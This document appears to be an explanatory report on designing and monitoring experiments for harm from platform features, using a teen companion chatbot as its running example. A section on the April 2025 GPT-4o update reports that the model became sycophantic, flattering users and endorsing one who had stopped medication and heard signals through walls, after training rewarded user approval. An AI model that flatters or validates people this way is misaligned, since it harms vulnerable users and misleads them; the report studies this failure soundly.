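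These figures compare each site with its own recent past, and the sites that complained most may have been the ones that lost most. Settles (2018), in *Facebook News Feed Changes*, a guide for publishers from the Media Development Investment Fund, used a method closer to difference-in-differences. The guide compared a group of news sites in the test countries with similar sites in the same regions, measuring how traffic from November 2017 to January 2018 differed from the same months a year earlier. Facebook's share of traffic fell more than twice as much in the test countries, and Settles estimated that this reduced total traffic by 10 to 20%. The Slovak outlet Denník N lost nearly half its views on Facebook, but its website's traffic fell by only 3% in November and 6% in December.

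Another of Settles' results raises doubts about parallel trends. Over all of 2017, traffic fell by more than 10% in the test countries, while it mostly rose at the comparison sites. The test ran for less than a quarter of that year. To cause a 10% annual fall on its own, it would have had to remove at least 40% of traffic while it lasted, far more than Settles' own estimate. The publishers in the test countries were probably losing traffic already, so some of the decline Settles measured may not have been due to Explore.

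Facebook ended the test in March 2018 because users disliked it. In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained that people in surveys were less satisfied with the posts they saw and that the separate feeds had not helped them connect with friends and family. Mosseri also acknowledged that the test had made important information harder to find, and promised to change how the company evaluated where to try new products. Facebook had measured the outcome it cared about, users' satisfaction, but learned of the damage to publishers and to public access to news through complaints.

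Nieman Lab asked Facebook why it had chosen these six countries and got no specific answer. In Vichet suggested testing a share of the people within a country instead. If Facebook had moved news out of the main feed for a random tenth of Guatemalans, a site facing a 66% loss would have lost about 7%, and the other nine-tenths would have been a far better control group than any neighbouring country. But Facebook would have learned little from such a small test about how publishers respond when their whole audience shrinks, such as by dismissing reporters or buying advertisements. To measure that, a company has to change the product across whole places, which it can still choose at random.

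### Releasing in random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every place eventually receives the new treatment, in an order that researchers choose at random. The name comes from the staircase shape that the design makes on a chart. Researchers in the Gambia used it in the 1980s to introduce hepatitis B vaccination for infants, when the country could not start everywhere at once. A platform that already releases features region by region would only need to randomize the order of the regions to use this design.

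Here is the design for the companion feature with four regions and five one-month periods.

| Order drawn by lot | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region | Without | **Chatbot** | **Chatbot** | **Chatbot** | **Chatbot** |
| Second region | Without | Without | **Chatbot** | **Chatbot** | **Chatbot** |
| Third region | Without | Without | Without | **Chatbot** | **Chatbot** |
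| Fourth region | Without | Without | Without | Without | **Chatbot** |

The first month gives a baseline for every region. In months 2, 3 and 4, researchers can compare regions with and without the chatbot at the same time of year. By month 5, every region has it. As in any rollout that grows over time, researchers have to compare regions within each month to avoid Simpson's paradox.

Drawing lots prevents the regions' prior trends from influencing the order. It also gives researchers a simple statistical test. Four regions can go in 24 orders. If the chatbot is harmless, the probability that the real order produces a larger estimate of harm than any of the other 23 would have is one in 24, or about 4%, just under the usual 5% threshold. With three regions there are only six orders, so the lowest possible probability is about 17%. A company would be wise to divide its market into a dozen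 regions or more.

The first region has the chatbot for three months before the last region gets it, so the trial can compare at most three months of use with no use. To study six months of use, each period would have to last two months and the whole trial ten months.

Randomising the order has drawbacks. If the four regions have 40, 30, 20 and 10 million users, releasing to the largest first would give the company 300 million user-months of the chatbot by the end of month 5. A random order would give 250 million on average, a sixth less. The company would also have to finish its translations and legal checks for every region before the draw, because any region could come first.

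A random order can be riskier too. A cautious company would begin with the smallest region, where the chatbot would reach 1 million teenagers. With a lottery, the first release would have a one-in-four chance of reaching 4 million. An ordinary 1% ramp in every region beforehand would catch crashes and other immediate faults, but not harm that develops slowly.

### New Mexico's order on Meta

Courts and legislatures can also make a product differ from place to place. On August 6, 2026, Santa Fe judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in New Mexico. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) lists a limit of 90 hours a month, restrictions on AI chatbots, mandatory warnings, and "like" counts hidden unless a parent turns them on. Adults may not message a child's account unless they are connected to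 it. *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (Fox Business, 2026) also reports restrictions on notifications and a five-year term for the measures.

Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, on the grounds that competitors use them too and Meta alone would suffer. Meta has no deadline for the changes and said it would appeal.

If the order takes effect, it will be a natural experiment on a scale that few researchers could arrange. They could compare New Mexico's teenagers with a synthetic control made from other states. Because the limits stop at 18, they could also check whether 17-year-olds improved relative to 19-year-olds in the same state, who live through the same local events. But several features of the case would make the results hard to interpret:

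- Meta must also pay $567 million. According to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026), $420 million of it is for treating young people, and part of the rest is for screening. If teenagers' mental health improves, the cause could be the therapy. Screening could have the opposite effect on the statistics, by finding cases that doctors would otherwise have missed.
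- The measures arrive as a package. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that the combination of features matters most for children, and that evidence on each one alone will be weaker. A single state could show whether the package works but not which part of it does.
- Other states may not stay unchanged. Later in August, Fortune (2026) reported a separate Meta settlement that included a night-time block for teenagers, which New Mexico's attorney general considered weaker than the state's own order. States where similar protections apply would no longer show what happens without them.
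- Meta may have to infer who is in New Mexico from internet addresses, which one law professor thought would work reasonably well. Every teenager it places in the wrong state makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory'*, quotes a requirement in the order to delete the accounts of children under 13 and all personal information collected from them. This protects the children's privacy, but researchers could not use the deleted records to study how the youngest users had fared. The court will supervise the measures, and one advocate told Huamani and Schuettler that the court could now evaluate whether they work. The measures Huamani and Schuettler describe do not include a duty to give researchers data on how teenagers use the apps.

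Because there is no deadline, Meta could apply the 90-hour limit to a random half of New Mexico's teenagers for the first six months, with the court's permission. Both halves would have the same access to treatment and live under the same laws, so a difference between them would be good evidence of the limit's effect.

### Access tiers for AI models

AI companies often divide users by the type of account they hold. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. As the company explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply. Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected users only. The testing firm Artificial Analysis nevertheless ranked it first on its index of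 model performance in October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*

A limited release like Carbon's may be a step towards a general one, but some access tiers are released at the same time to different groups, as Mythos and Fable were. Comparing harm between their users would be a poor way to measure the value of Fable's safeguards, because a hospital laboratory and a member of the public would behave differently even with identical software.

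Vetted users are good at finding certain faults. A security researcher, for example, knows what a dangerous answer looks like, can try many ways to get one, and can describe the problem precisely. A few hundred such people may find weaknesses that millions of ordinary users would never notice or report.

Trials among approved organisations are poor evidence about slow harm to the public. Their users are adults with a task to complete, and they are unlikely to talk to a chatbot late at night because they have nobody else to talk to. Vetting is also meant to keep out people who would misuse a model, so a trial that finds little misuse among approved users shows little about misuse after a general release.

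Vetted users are also usually too few to rule out a rare harm. If 10,000 of them had no serious events in a month, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, using a 95% confidence limit. That is three times the normal rate among the companion app's teenagers. The same limit would apply even if the vetted users resembled those teenagers in every way.

A company can still learn more from an access tier than most companies probably do. If 20,000 people apply to use the companion feature early and there is room for 10,000, the company can choose whom to admit by lottery and survey all the applicants. Those who lose the lottery were just as keen to have the chatbot, so they make a much better control group than people who never asked for it. The result would apply only to eager early users, and the company would need teenagers among the applicants to learn anything about teenagers.

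## Reading results as they arrive and deciding when to stop

A trial of the companion feature would produce results from its first day. Suppose the company gives the chatbot to 1 million teenagers, keeps another million without it, and counts serious events in both groups for five months. If the chatbot is harmless, each group should have about 100 events a month. If the chatbot group had 180 in the first month, the company should not wait until the fifth month to act. But if it checks the counts every month and acts on the first significant difference, it will too often act on a difference that arose by chance.

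### How repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary test divides the difference between two groups by its standard error to give a z-score. For event counts in groups of equal size, this is the difference between the counts divided by the square root of their sum, so 120 events against 100 gives 20/√220, or 1.35. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

If the chatbot has no effect, a single look still has a 5% chance of producing such a score. In 1969 Peter Armitage and two other statisticians calculated how this chance grows with the number of evenly spaced looks.

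| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |

Ten tests on ten separate sets of data would have a 40% chance of a false alarm. The chance is lower here because each look includes all the earlier data, so the z-score changes gradually. But the chance of a false alarm keeps rising with more looks, and someone who never stops looking is certain to find a "significant" result eventually.

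Xu and colleagues write that running a test until it becomes significant is one of the three most common mistakes at LinkedIn. At a training session for engineers and product managers, almost everyone admitted to making at least one of the three. Uber data scientists Feng and Zhao tried monitoring rollouts continuously with an ordinary test and found that its false alarm rate was 50%.

### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

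Drug researchers usually plan a few looks at the data and require stronger evidence at each one than they would if they tested only once. Statisticians call this a group sequential design. Stuart Pocock published one standard set of stopping boundaries in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published another in 1979. The table gives the z-score at which a trial with five evenly spaced looks would stop. Both designs keep the total false alarm rate at 5%.

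| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and falls almost to the ordinary 1.96. If the control group had 100 serious events in the first month, the company would need 138 in the chatbot group to stop under Pocock's boundary and 176 under O'Brien and Fleming's. By the fifth month, with 500 events in the control group, it would need 580 under Pocock's and 567 under O'Brien and Fleming's.

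Pocock's boundary can therefore detect a large effect sooner, but it makes the final test harder to pass. Keeping 80% power in a trial with five looks means planning for about 23% more users than with one look under Pocock's boundary, and about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's.

Stopping early for benefit also leaves less evidence about harm. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, advises companies not to look at results so early that a trial could end before it had enough patients and follow-up to assess safety. The FDA marks the draft as not for implementation, so its 2019 guidance still applies in the United States. Some companies object to the draft's requirement that they justify any design that can change during a trial, which they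 argued takes more effort than justifying an ordinary design. Eglovitch (2026) reported their comments to the European Medicines Agency in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*.

### Alpha spending

The boundaries in the table assume five evenly spaced looks, but a meeting may move, or events may arrive faster than expected. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 by treating the false alarm rate, which statisticians call alpha, as a budget. Before the trial, the researchers choose a rule for how much of the budget they may spend in total by the time they have a given share of the data. They can then calculate the boundary for each look when it happens.

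Suppose the company expects 1,000 serious events across both groups and decides to spend its 5% false-positive rate in proportion to the events so far. It first looks after 200 events, when it can spend 1%, which gives a boundary of 2.58. A news story about another company's chatbot then prompts it to look again after 500 events. It can now spend up to 2.5% in total, which leaves 1.5% for this look and gives a boundary of about 2.38. The remaining 2.5% is available for later looks.

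The company can respond to the news story because the story is unrelated to the trial's results, but it could not schedule an extra look just because the last one had come close to the boundary. Ho and Thomas (2026) warn in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* that timing an analysis around a promising trend, or extending the trial because of one, removes the guarantee on false alarms unless the researchers correct for it.

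### Wald's sequential test

Other tests let researchers check the results as often as they like, at any time. The oldest is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in a 1947 book. It compares two specific possibilities, for example that the chatbot has no effect or that it raises the rate of serious events by a fifth. It tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the data are under the second possibility as under the first.

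If the chatbot has no effect on serious events, each new one has a 50% chance of being in the chatbot group. If the chatbot raises their rate by a fifth, the chance is 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%. Each event in the chatbot group therefore multiplies the ratio by 54.5/50, or 1.09, and each event in the control group multiplies it by 45.5/50, or 0.91.

Wald's test stops when the ratio reaches either of two boundaries:

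upper boundary = (1 − *β*)/*α*  lower boundary = *β*/(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the intended false alarm rate and *β* is the chance of missing a real effect. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, analysts conclude that there is harm when the ratio reaches 16 and no harm when it falls to 0.21.

If the chatbot raised the rate by a fifth and the events arrived exactly as expected, the ratio would be 2.5 after one month, 6.2 after two and 15.3 after three. It would pass 16 on the second day of the fourth month. If the chatbot had no effect, the ratio would be 0.44 after one month and 0.19 after two, so the test would have stopped by then.

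Repeated looks do little damage because, when the chatbot is harmless, the ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's average fortune stays at $1 however long the game lasts, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. A company that stops only when the ratio reaches 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if it looks after every event. With an upper boundary of 16, the same argument gives a limit of 6.25%, though many harmless trials end at the lower boundary before they can cause a false alarm. *YEAST* (2024) describes testing by betting, a recent family of methods that builds on this idea. Researchers also use versions of Wald's test to monitor new vaccines.

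If both possibilities are specified correctly and someone checks the results continuously, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer users on average. But when the true effect lies between the two possibilities, the ratio can stay between the boundaries for a long time. Ho and Thomas adapted the test for the software company Atlassian and compared 46 Atlassian experiments with the fixed lengths they would otherwise have had. The median experiment needed 45.5% fewer users, but one needed 3.4 times as many.

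### Intervals that hold at every moment

A company rarely knows how large a harm to expect. A mixture sequential probability ratio test handles this by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible effects. Zhao and colleagues use this version at Uber, and they give it as a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups:

(*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₀) ± √[ *V*(*V* + *τ*)/*τ* × (−2 ln *α* − ln(*V*/(*V* + *τ*))) ]

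Here *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₀ are the averages with and without the feature, and *V* is the variance of the difference between them, which shrinks as data arrive. The company chooses *τ* in advance to set the effect size the test detects best. Zhao and colleagues show that the test needs the least data when *τ* is the square of the true effect.

Suppose 10,000 teenagers in each group complete the PHQ-8, and the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance *V* is then 2 × 25/10,000, or 0.005. If the company most wants to detect a difference of 0.2 points, it sets *τ* to 0.04. The formula gives a margin of ±0.21 points, compared with ±0.14 for an ordinary 95% interval. To reduce the margin to ±0.14, the company would need about 25,000 teenagers in each group.

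An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect if the company calculates it once. With the wider interval, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true effect, however many times the company calculates it. Statisticians call such a series a confidence sequence. The company could check the latest interval daily and withdraw the chatbot as soon as the whole interval was above zero. It could also decide in advance that a rise of less than 0.3 points was tolerable, and end the trial once the whole interval was below 0.3.

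### Correlated data

These tests assume that each observation is independent, but a platform collects many observations from the same people. Feng and Zhao report that when Uber replaced its ordinary test with a sequential one, the false alarm rate fell only from 50% to just over 30%. The system was treating each session as independent, although sessions by the same person tend to be similar.

Suppose 1,000 teenagers each open the app 10 times, and any two sessions by the same teenager have a correlation of 0.2. The true standard error is 1.67 times what it would be if all 10,000 sessions were independent. A company that assumed independence would have a false alarm rate of about 24%, even if it looked at the results only once.

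Uber corrected the variance with the delete-a-group jackknife, which randomly divides the users in each group into, say, 10 sets, keeping all of a person's sessions together. It then recalculates the average 10 times, leaving out one set each time. If sessions by the same person are alike, these averages vary more, and the estimated variance rises. The correction brought the false alarm rate down to 5%. Zhao and colleagues found that it had about as much statistical power as slower methods that need every raw record.

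The rollout system has since caught real faults. When Uber let users in one city log in with their phone numbers, many could not sign in, and trips fell. The test detected the drop, and Uber found the problem before the feature reached the rest of the country.

The same issue affects daily data. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, a paper from Meta, calculate how many days of independent data a test really has:

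effective days = *t*²/(sum of the correlations between all pairs of days)

A test that has run for *t* days has *t*²/*S* effective days, where *S* is the sum of the correlations between all ordered pairs of days, including each day's correlation of 1 with itself. If any two different days have a correlation of 0.2, a 14-day test has only 3.9 effective days. Mood probably changes slowly in many teenagers, so a daily mood survey of the same teenagers would add little after the first few answers.

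Ho and Thomas avoid the problem by counting each user once, after a fixed period such as seven days. For the companion feature, the period could be three months, which would also give the harm time to develop. But most of the teenagers would get the chatbot on the first day, so the first result would arrive after all of them had used it for three months. The E20 draft notes the same difficulty in medical trials, where adaptive designs may be unsuitable if patients enrol quickly and outcomes take a long time to measure.

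### Group sequential or always valid?

*A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) calls tests that run indefinitely a natural choice for large platforms because they have plenty of users. Perini and colleagues disagree, arguing that product teams work to deadlines and that a test with no end date reserves part of its false alarm budget for looks that will never happen. They favour group sequential designs and compared several with Meta's standard 14-day test. All the designs had a false alarm rate of at most 10%, at least 80% power and daily looks from the fifth day.

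| Design | Longest possible test | Average length in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 14 days | 14 days |
| Pocock | 21 days | 9.4 days |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 17 days | 9.0 days |
| Predictive probability | 17 days | 8.2 days |

Perini and colleagues propose a predictive probability design, which estimates each day how likely the final result is to pass the usual test. The team launches the feature if that probability is very high and abandons it if it is very low. On about 2,000 real experiments, the design cut the average length to 8.0 days. The researchers left a comparison with always-valid tests for later work, so their results don't settle the disagreement.

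For a safety trial, the choice between a group sequential design and a confidence sequence depends on whether the trial has a natural end. A group sequential design is better for a five-month trial with monthly looks because it has more power for a given number of users. A confidence sequence is better for a permanent holdout, which has no final look.

### Stopping for harm on weaker evidence

A trial can have one stopping boundary for benefit and another for harm. If the chatbot seems to reduce serious events, the company loses little by continuing the trial, and the extra months may reveal other problems. If it seems to increase them, every extra month exposes a million teenagers to a probable harm. The company should therefore be willing to stop for harm on weaker evidence, even though it will withdraw more harmless features by mistake.

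For the five-month trial, the company could use O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for benefit, with a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit that isn't there. For harm, it could use a constant z-score of 2.12, which has about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the five looks. The table shows the total number of serious events at which the chatbot group would cross each boundary if the control group had exactly 100 a month. It also shows a stricter harm boundary for comparison, and the expected totals if the chatbot raises the rate by a fifth.

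| Month | Control group | Stop for benefit | Stop for harm | Stop for harm, O'Brien-Fleming | Expected if the rate rises by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 or fewer | 133 or more | 176 or more | 120 |
| 2 | 200 | 140 or fewer | 245 or more | 270 or more | 240 |
| 3 | 300 | 238 or fewer | 355 or more | 369 or more | 360 |
| 4 | 400 | 338 or fewer | 463 or more | 468 or more | 480 |
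| 5 | 500 | 437 or fewer | 570 or more | 567 or more | 600 |

If the events arrived as expected, the looser boundary would stop the trial in the third month and the stricter one in the fourth. Real counts would vary, so at the third look the total would be past the looser boundary in about 58% of trials and past the stricter one in about 38%. By the fifth month, each design would have detected the harm in roughly 85% of trials, so the main advantage of the looser boundary is earlier detection.

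Whether the looser boundary is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common harmful features are. Suppose the company tests 100 features and five of them raise the rate of serious events by a fifth. The looser boundary would wrongly stop two or three more of the harmless features. It would stop the harmful ones almost a month sooner on average, which would prevent about 90 serious events, or nearly 40 for each extra false alarm. If only one feature in 100 were harmful, it would prevent about seven for each extra false alarm. Many people would still accept that trade, since the company can turn a harmless feature back on.

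LinkedIn's rollout rule does the opposite and allows far more wrong approvals than wrong blocks. That may be reasonable when the risk is a drop in page views, but it would be hard to defend when the risk is hospital admissions.

A trial that stops early will usually exaggerate the harm. In the table, the company can stop in the first month only if the chatbot group has at least a third more events than the control group. If the true increase is a fifth, every trial that stops then will overstate it. Ho and Thomas correct for this by using simulations to find which true effects would make the observed result typical. In one set of simulations with a true increase of 10%, the correction reduced the median error from 1.4 percentage points to 0.03. It worked less well when each interim analysis added a large batch of data, and sometimes made the estimate worse. A company that has just withdrawn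 a feature should still report the corrected figure, because the uncorrected one could mislead anyone deciding whether to bring the feature back.

### Harm that appears late

All the tests above combine the data since the start of the trial, which can hide a harm that builds up over time. Suppose the chatbot has no effect for three months, then raises the rate of serious events by 30%. After five months the totals would be 560 events against 500, which would not cross the harm boundary. The last two months alone would be 260 against 200, with a z-score of 2.8. The company could plan for this by adding a second endpoint that counts only events after a teenager's third month with the chatbot, and reserving part of the false alarm budget for it.

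Wald's test would do worse, because it would probably end the trial within two months with a finding of no harm, before any harm had begun. Stopping because an effect looks unlikely, which statisticians call stopping for futility, is a major reason sequential tests save time. At Atlassian, 38 of the 46 experiments ended this way. For product teams, this frees up users for the next idea. In a trial for structural harm, it would mean declaring the chatbot safe because nothing had happened yet. A platform should not stop for futility until users have had the feature for as long as the harm might take to appear.

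### What to fix in advance

The E20 draft asks drug companies to specify the number and timing of looks, the statistical methods and the stopping rules before a trial begins. A platform would have to do the same, and also say what each result would make it do. A plan for the companion feature might look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Main endpoint | Serious events among 1 million teenagers with the chatbot and 1 million without it |
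| Looks | At the end of each month for five months |
| Harm boundary | A z-score of 2.12 at any look |
| Benefit boundary | O'Brien-Fleming, from the third month onwards |
| If the trial crosses the harm boundary | Turn off the chatbot for all teenagers within a day |
| If it crosses the benefit boundary | Offer the chatbot to the control group |
| If it crosses neither by month five | Keep the control group, do not describe the chatbot as safe, and start a longer trial |

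The last row matters because an inconclusive result is common, and without a rule the company would probably treat it as permission to expand. The plan also has to limit the number of measures the company tests. With 20 independent measures of harm, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless chatbot would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a stricter threshold for each measure when a system monitors several, but this makes real harm on any one measure harder to detect.

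A company could also write a good plan and then hesitate to follow it. Perini and colleagues describe experimenters who see a test cross its boundary and wait for more data to confirm the result. Ignoring a signal to abandon a feature gives the feature more chances to pass by luck, which raises the false alarm rate above its stated level. Perini and colleagues therefore want an automated agent to carry out each decision unless a data-quality check specified in the plan fails.

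Medical guidance allows more room for judgement. The E20 draft recommends futility rules that researchers can override without raising the false alarm rate, because they may need to consider other evidence about safety. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on adaptive trial designs*, the FDA's 2019 guidance says that companies that want the option to depart from their plan should state what might lead them to do so and use methods that don't depend on following the plan exactly.

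A platform can combine the two approaches when monitoring for harm. Software could turn off the chatbot when the trial crosses the boundary, and an independent data monitoring committee could then decide whether to restore it. A false alarm would leave some teenagers without the chatbot for a few weeks, whereas waiting a month to confirm a real harm would lead to about 20 more serious events in the chatbot group.

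## Choosing outcomes that can reveal harm

The five-month plan for the companion feature would stop the trial if serious events rose among teenagers with the chatbot. If the company had instead chosen a main endpoint such as the share of teenagers who open the app each day, that share might have risen because the chatbot was making them more withdrawn. The company would then have released a harmful feature even if the trial had plenty of users, a proper control group and a correct stopping boundary, and adding users would only have made it more confident in that decision.

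### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with ChatGPT. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model that people got by default, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before a release:

1. Automated tests score the model on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
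2. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour talk to it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
3. Safety tests, which a model has to pass, look mostly for direct harm by malicious users. They also cover answers on subjects such as suicide.
4. An A/B test gives the model to a small number of users. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use.

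None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines told the model to avoid it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

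Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that some testers found the model slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to the unease of a few experts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a case in which ChatGPT praised someone who said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

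The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating as one measure in the A/B test of the finished model. Since users had rewarded flattery during training, their approval in the test was poor evidence that the model was good for them. A larger test with the same endpoints would probably have led to the same mistake, because it would only have measured the same outcomes more precisely.

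The late-March version that OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. An A/B test against the current version can only show whether a new version is worse, so if the current version already does harm, a new version that does equal harm will pass.

### What OpenAI has changed since

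OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give expert testers more weight, and announce even small updates. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before release. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

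Better evidence came later that year. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. The director of the Stanford lab told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation, while OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The company also began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and encouraging users to take breaks.

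After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Without a control group, nobody can say how many of them would have shown the same signs anyway. Searching for crises would also miss a small decline in mood among millions of users whose conversations look ordinary.

The pressure to increase use continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

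### From clicks to health

*Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that courts require platforms to add measures of harm to their experiments. It orders possible outcomes from those that change quickly to those that develop over months or years. The table applies this idea to the companion feature, using rough estimates of speed and strength.

| Outcome | Example | How fast it changes | How well it predicts the next outcome |
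|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the platform | Minutes spent with the chatbot after midnight | Hours or days | Poorly, because long use can mean enjoyment or dependence |
| Reported bad experiences | Feeling worse about one's life because of something on the app | Days or weeks | Moderately, because people react differently to the same experience |
| Intermediate signs | Lost sleep, less time with friends | Weeks or months | Fairly well, though low mood can also cause them |
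| Health | PHQ-8 score, diagnosis of depression, admission for self-harm | Months or years | Not applicable, because this is the harm itself |

Behaviour is easy to measure because the app records it for every user, but its meaning is often unclear. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who were already struggling may have used it most. The time of day can make the measure more informative, since a teenager who talks to a chatbot at 2 a.m. on a school night is probably losing sleep.

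Health is hardest to measure in an experiment because so much else affects it. Lubin and colleagues recommend that platforms' own tests measure experiences and intermediate signs, while outside researchers survey long-term health. This split would be a mistake for the companion feature if the outside researchers could not tell who was in the treatment and control groups, because there would then be no randomised comparison for the harms that take longest to appear. Lubin and colleagues suggest that researchers could survey people in a platform's holdout, with privacy protections, but do not require it.

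They also want separate results for the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 0.1%. A trial should define these groups by how much people used the chatbot before the trial began. If the chatbot turns light users into heavy ones, the heaviest users in the treatment group will be different kinds of people from those in the control group, and comparing them will give a biased answer.

### Why 0.08% and 11% can both be right

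Lubin and colleagues cite a Facebook report that only 0.08% of content views were of material that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. In surveys, however, 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds said they had been bullied in the past seven days. The 11% figure matches a survey of Instagram users, so the two figures probably describe different apps, but both could be accurate even for a single app.

One figure is a share of views and the other is a share of people. If rule-breaking posts were scattered at random, a teenager who saw 146 items in a week, or only about 21 a day, would have an 11% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9992¹⁴⁶ ≈ 0.11). At 150 items a day, the chance over the week would be 57%.

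This calculation doesn't fully explain the gap, because people can see a bullying post without being bullied themselves. The definitions of bullying also differ. Reviewers check a sample of posts against a written policy, while teenagers report what happened to them. A joke that looks harmless to a reviewer may be the tenth that week about the same pupil. In the 0.08% figure, a stranger's view of a cruel post also counts the same as the victim's.

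These differences matter when a company tests a feature. A redesigned feed might raise total views by 25% and views of rule-breaking content by 10%. The share of views that went to rule-breaking content would then fall from 0.08% to 0.07%. The company could report an improvement even though users were seeing more bullying. A survey might reveal the increase.

Instagram's survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, also covered other harms. Over seven days, 21% of 13-to-15-year-olds saw content that made them feel worse about themselves, 13% received an unwanted sexual advance, and 8% saw content that showed or encouraged self-harm. Lubin and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys are subjective, harder to collect than clicks, and probably less sensitive to product changes than measures of content or behaviour. Single questions are generally less reliable than the longer scales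 that academic researchers have tested.

A trial of the companion feature would need to ask both groups the same questions, such as "Has anything on this app made you feel worse about your life?" Teenagers without the chatbot couldn't meaningfully answer "Has the chatbot upset you?" The company should also survey teenagers who have left the app, by email if necessary. If the chatbot drove away the unhappiest ones, a survey inside the app would miss them and make the treatment group look happier than it was.

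Meta has agreed to some measurement of this kind. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that Meta settled with more than 40 state attorneys general for about $18 billion in August 2026. Meta said it would regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences. Scientific American reports that the settlement also creates a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. Regular surveys would show whether bad experiences were becoming more common, but not which features were responsible.

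### When a fast outcome can replace a slow one

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a quick measure that replaces a slower one. Surrogates can mislead even when the theory behind them is sensible. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

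For the companion feature, sleep might stand in for mood. A simple model shows what this assumes:

effect on mood = (effect on sleep × effect of sleep on mood) + effect by other routes

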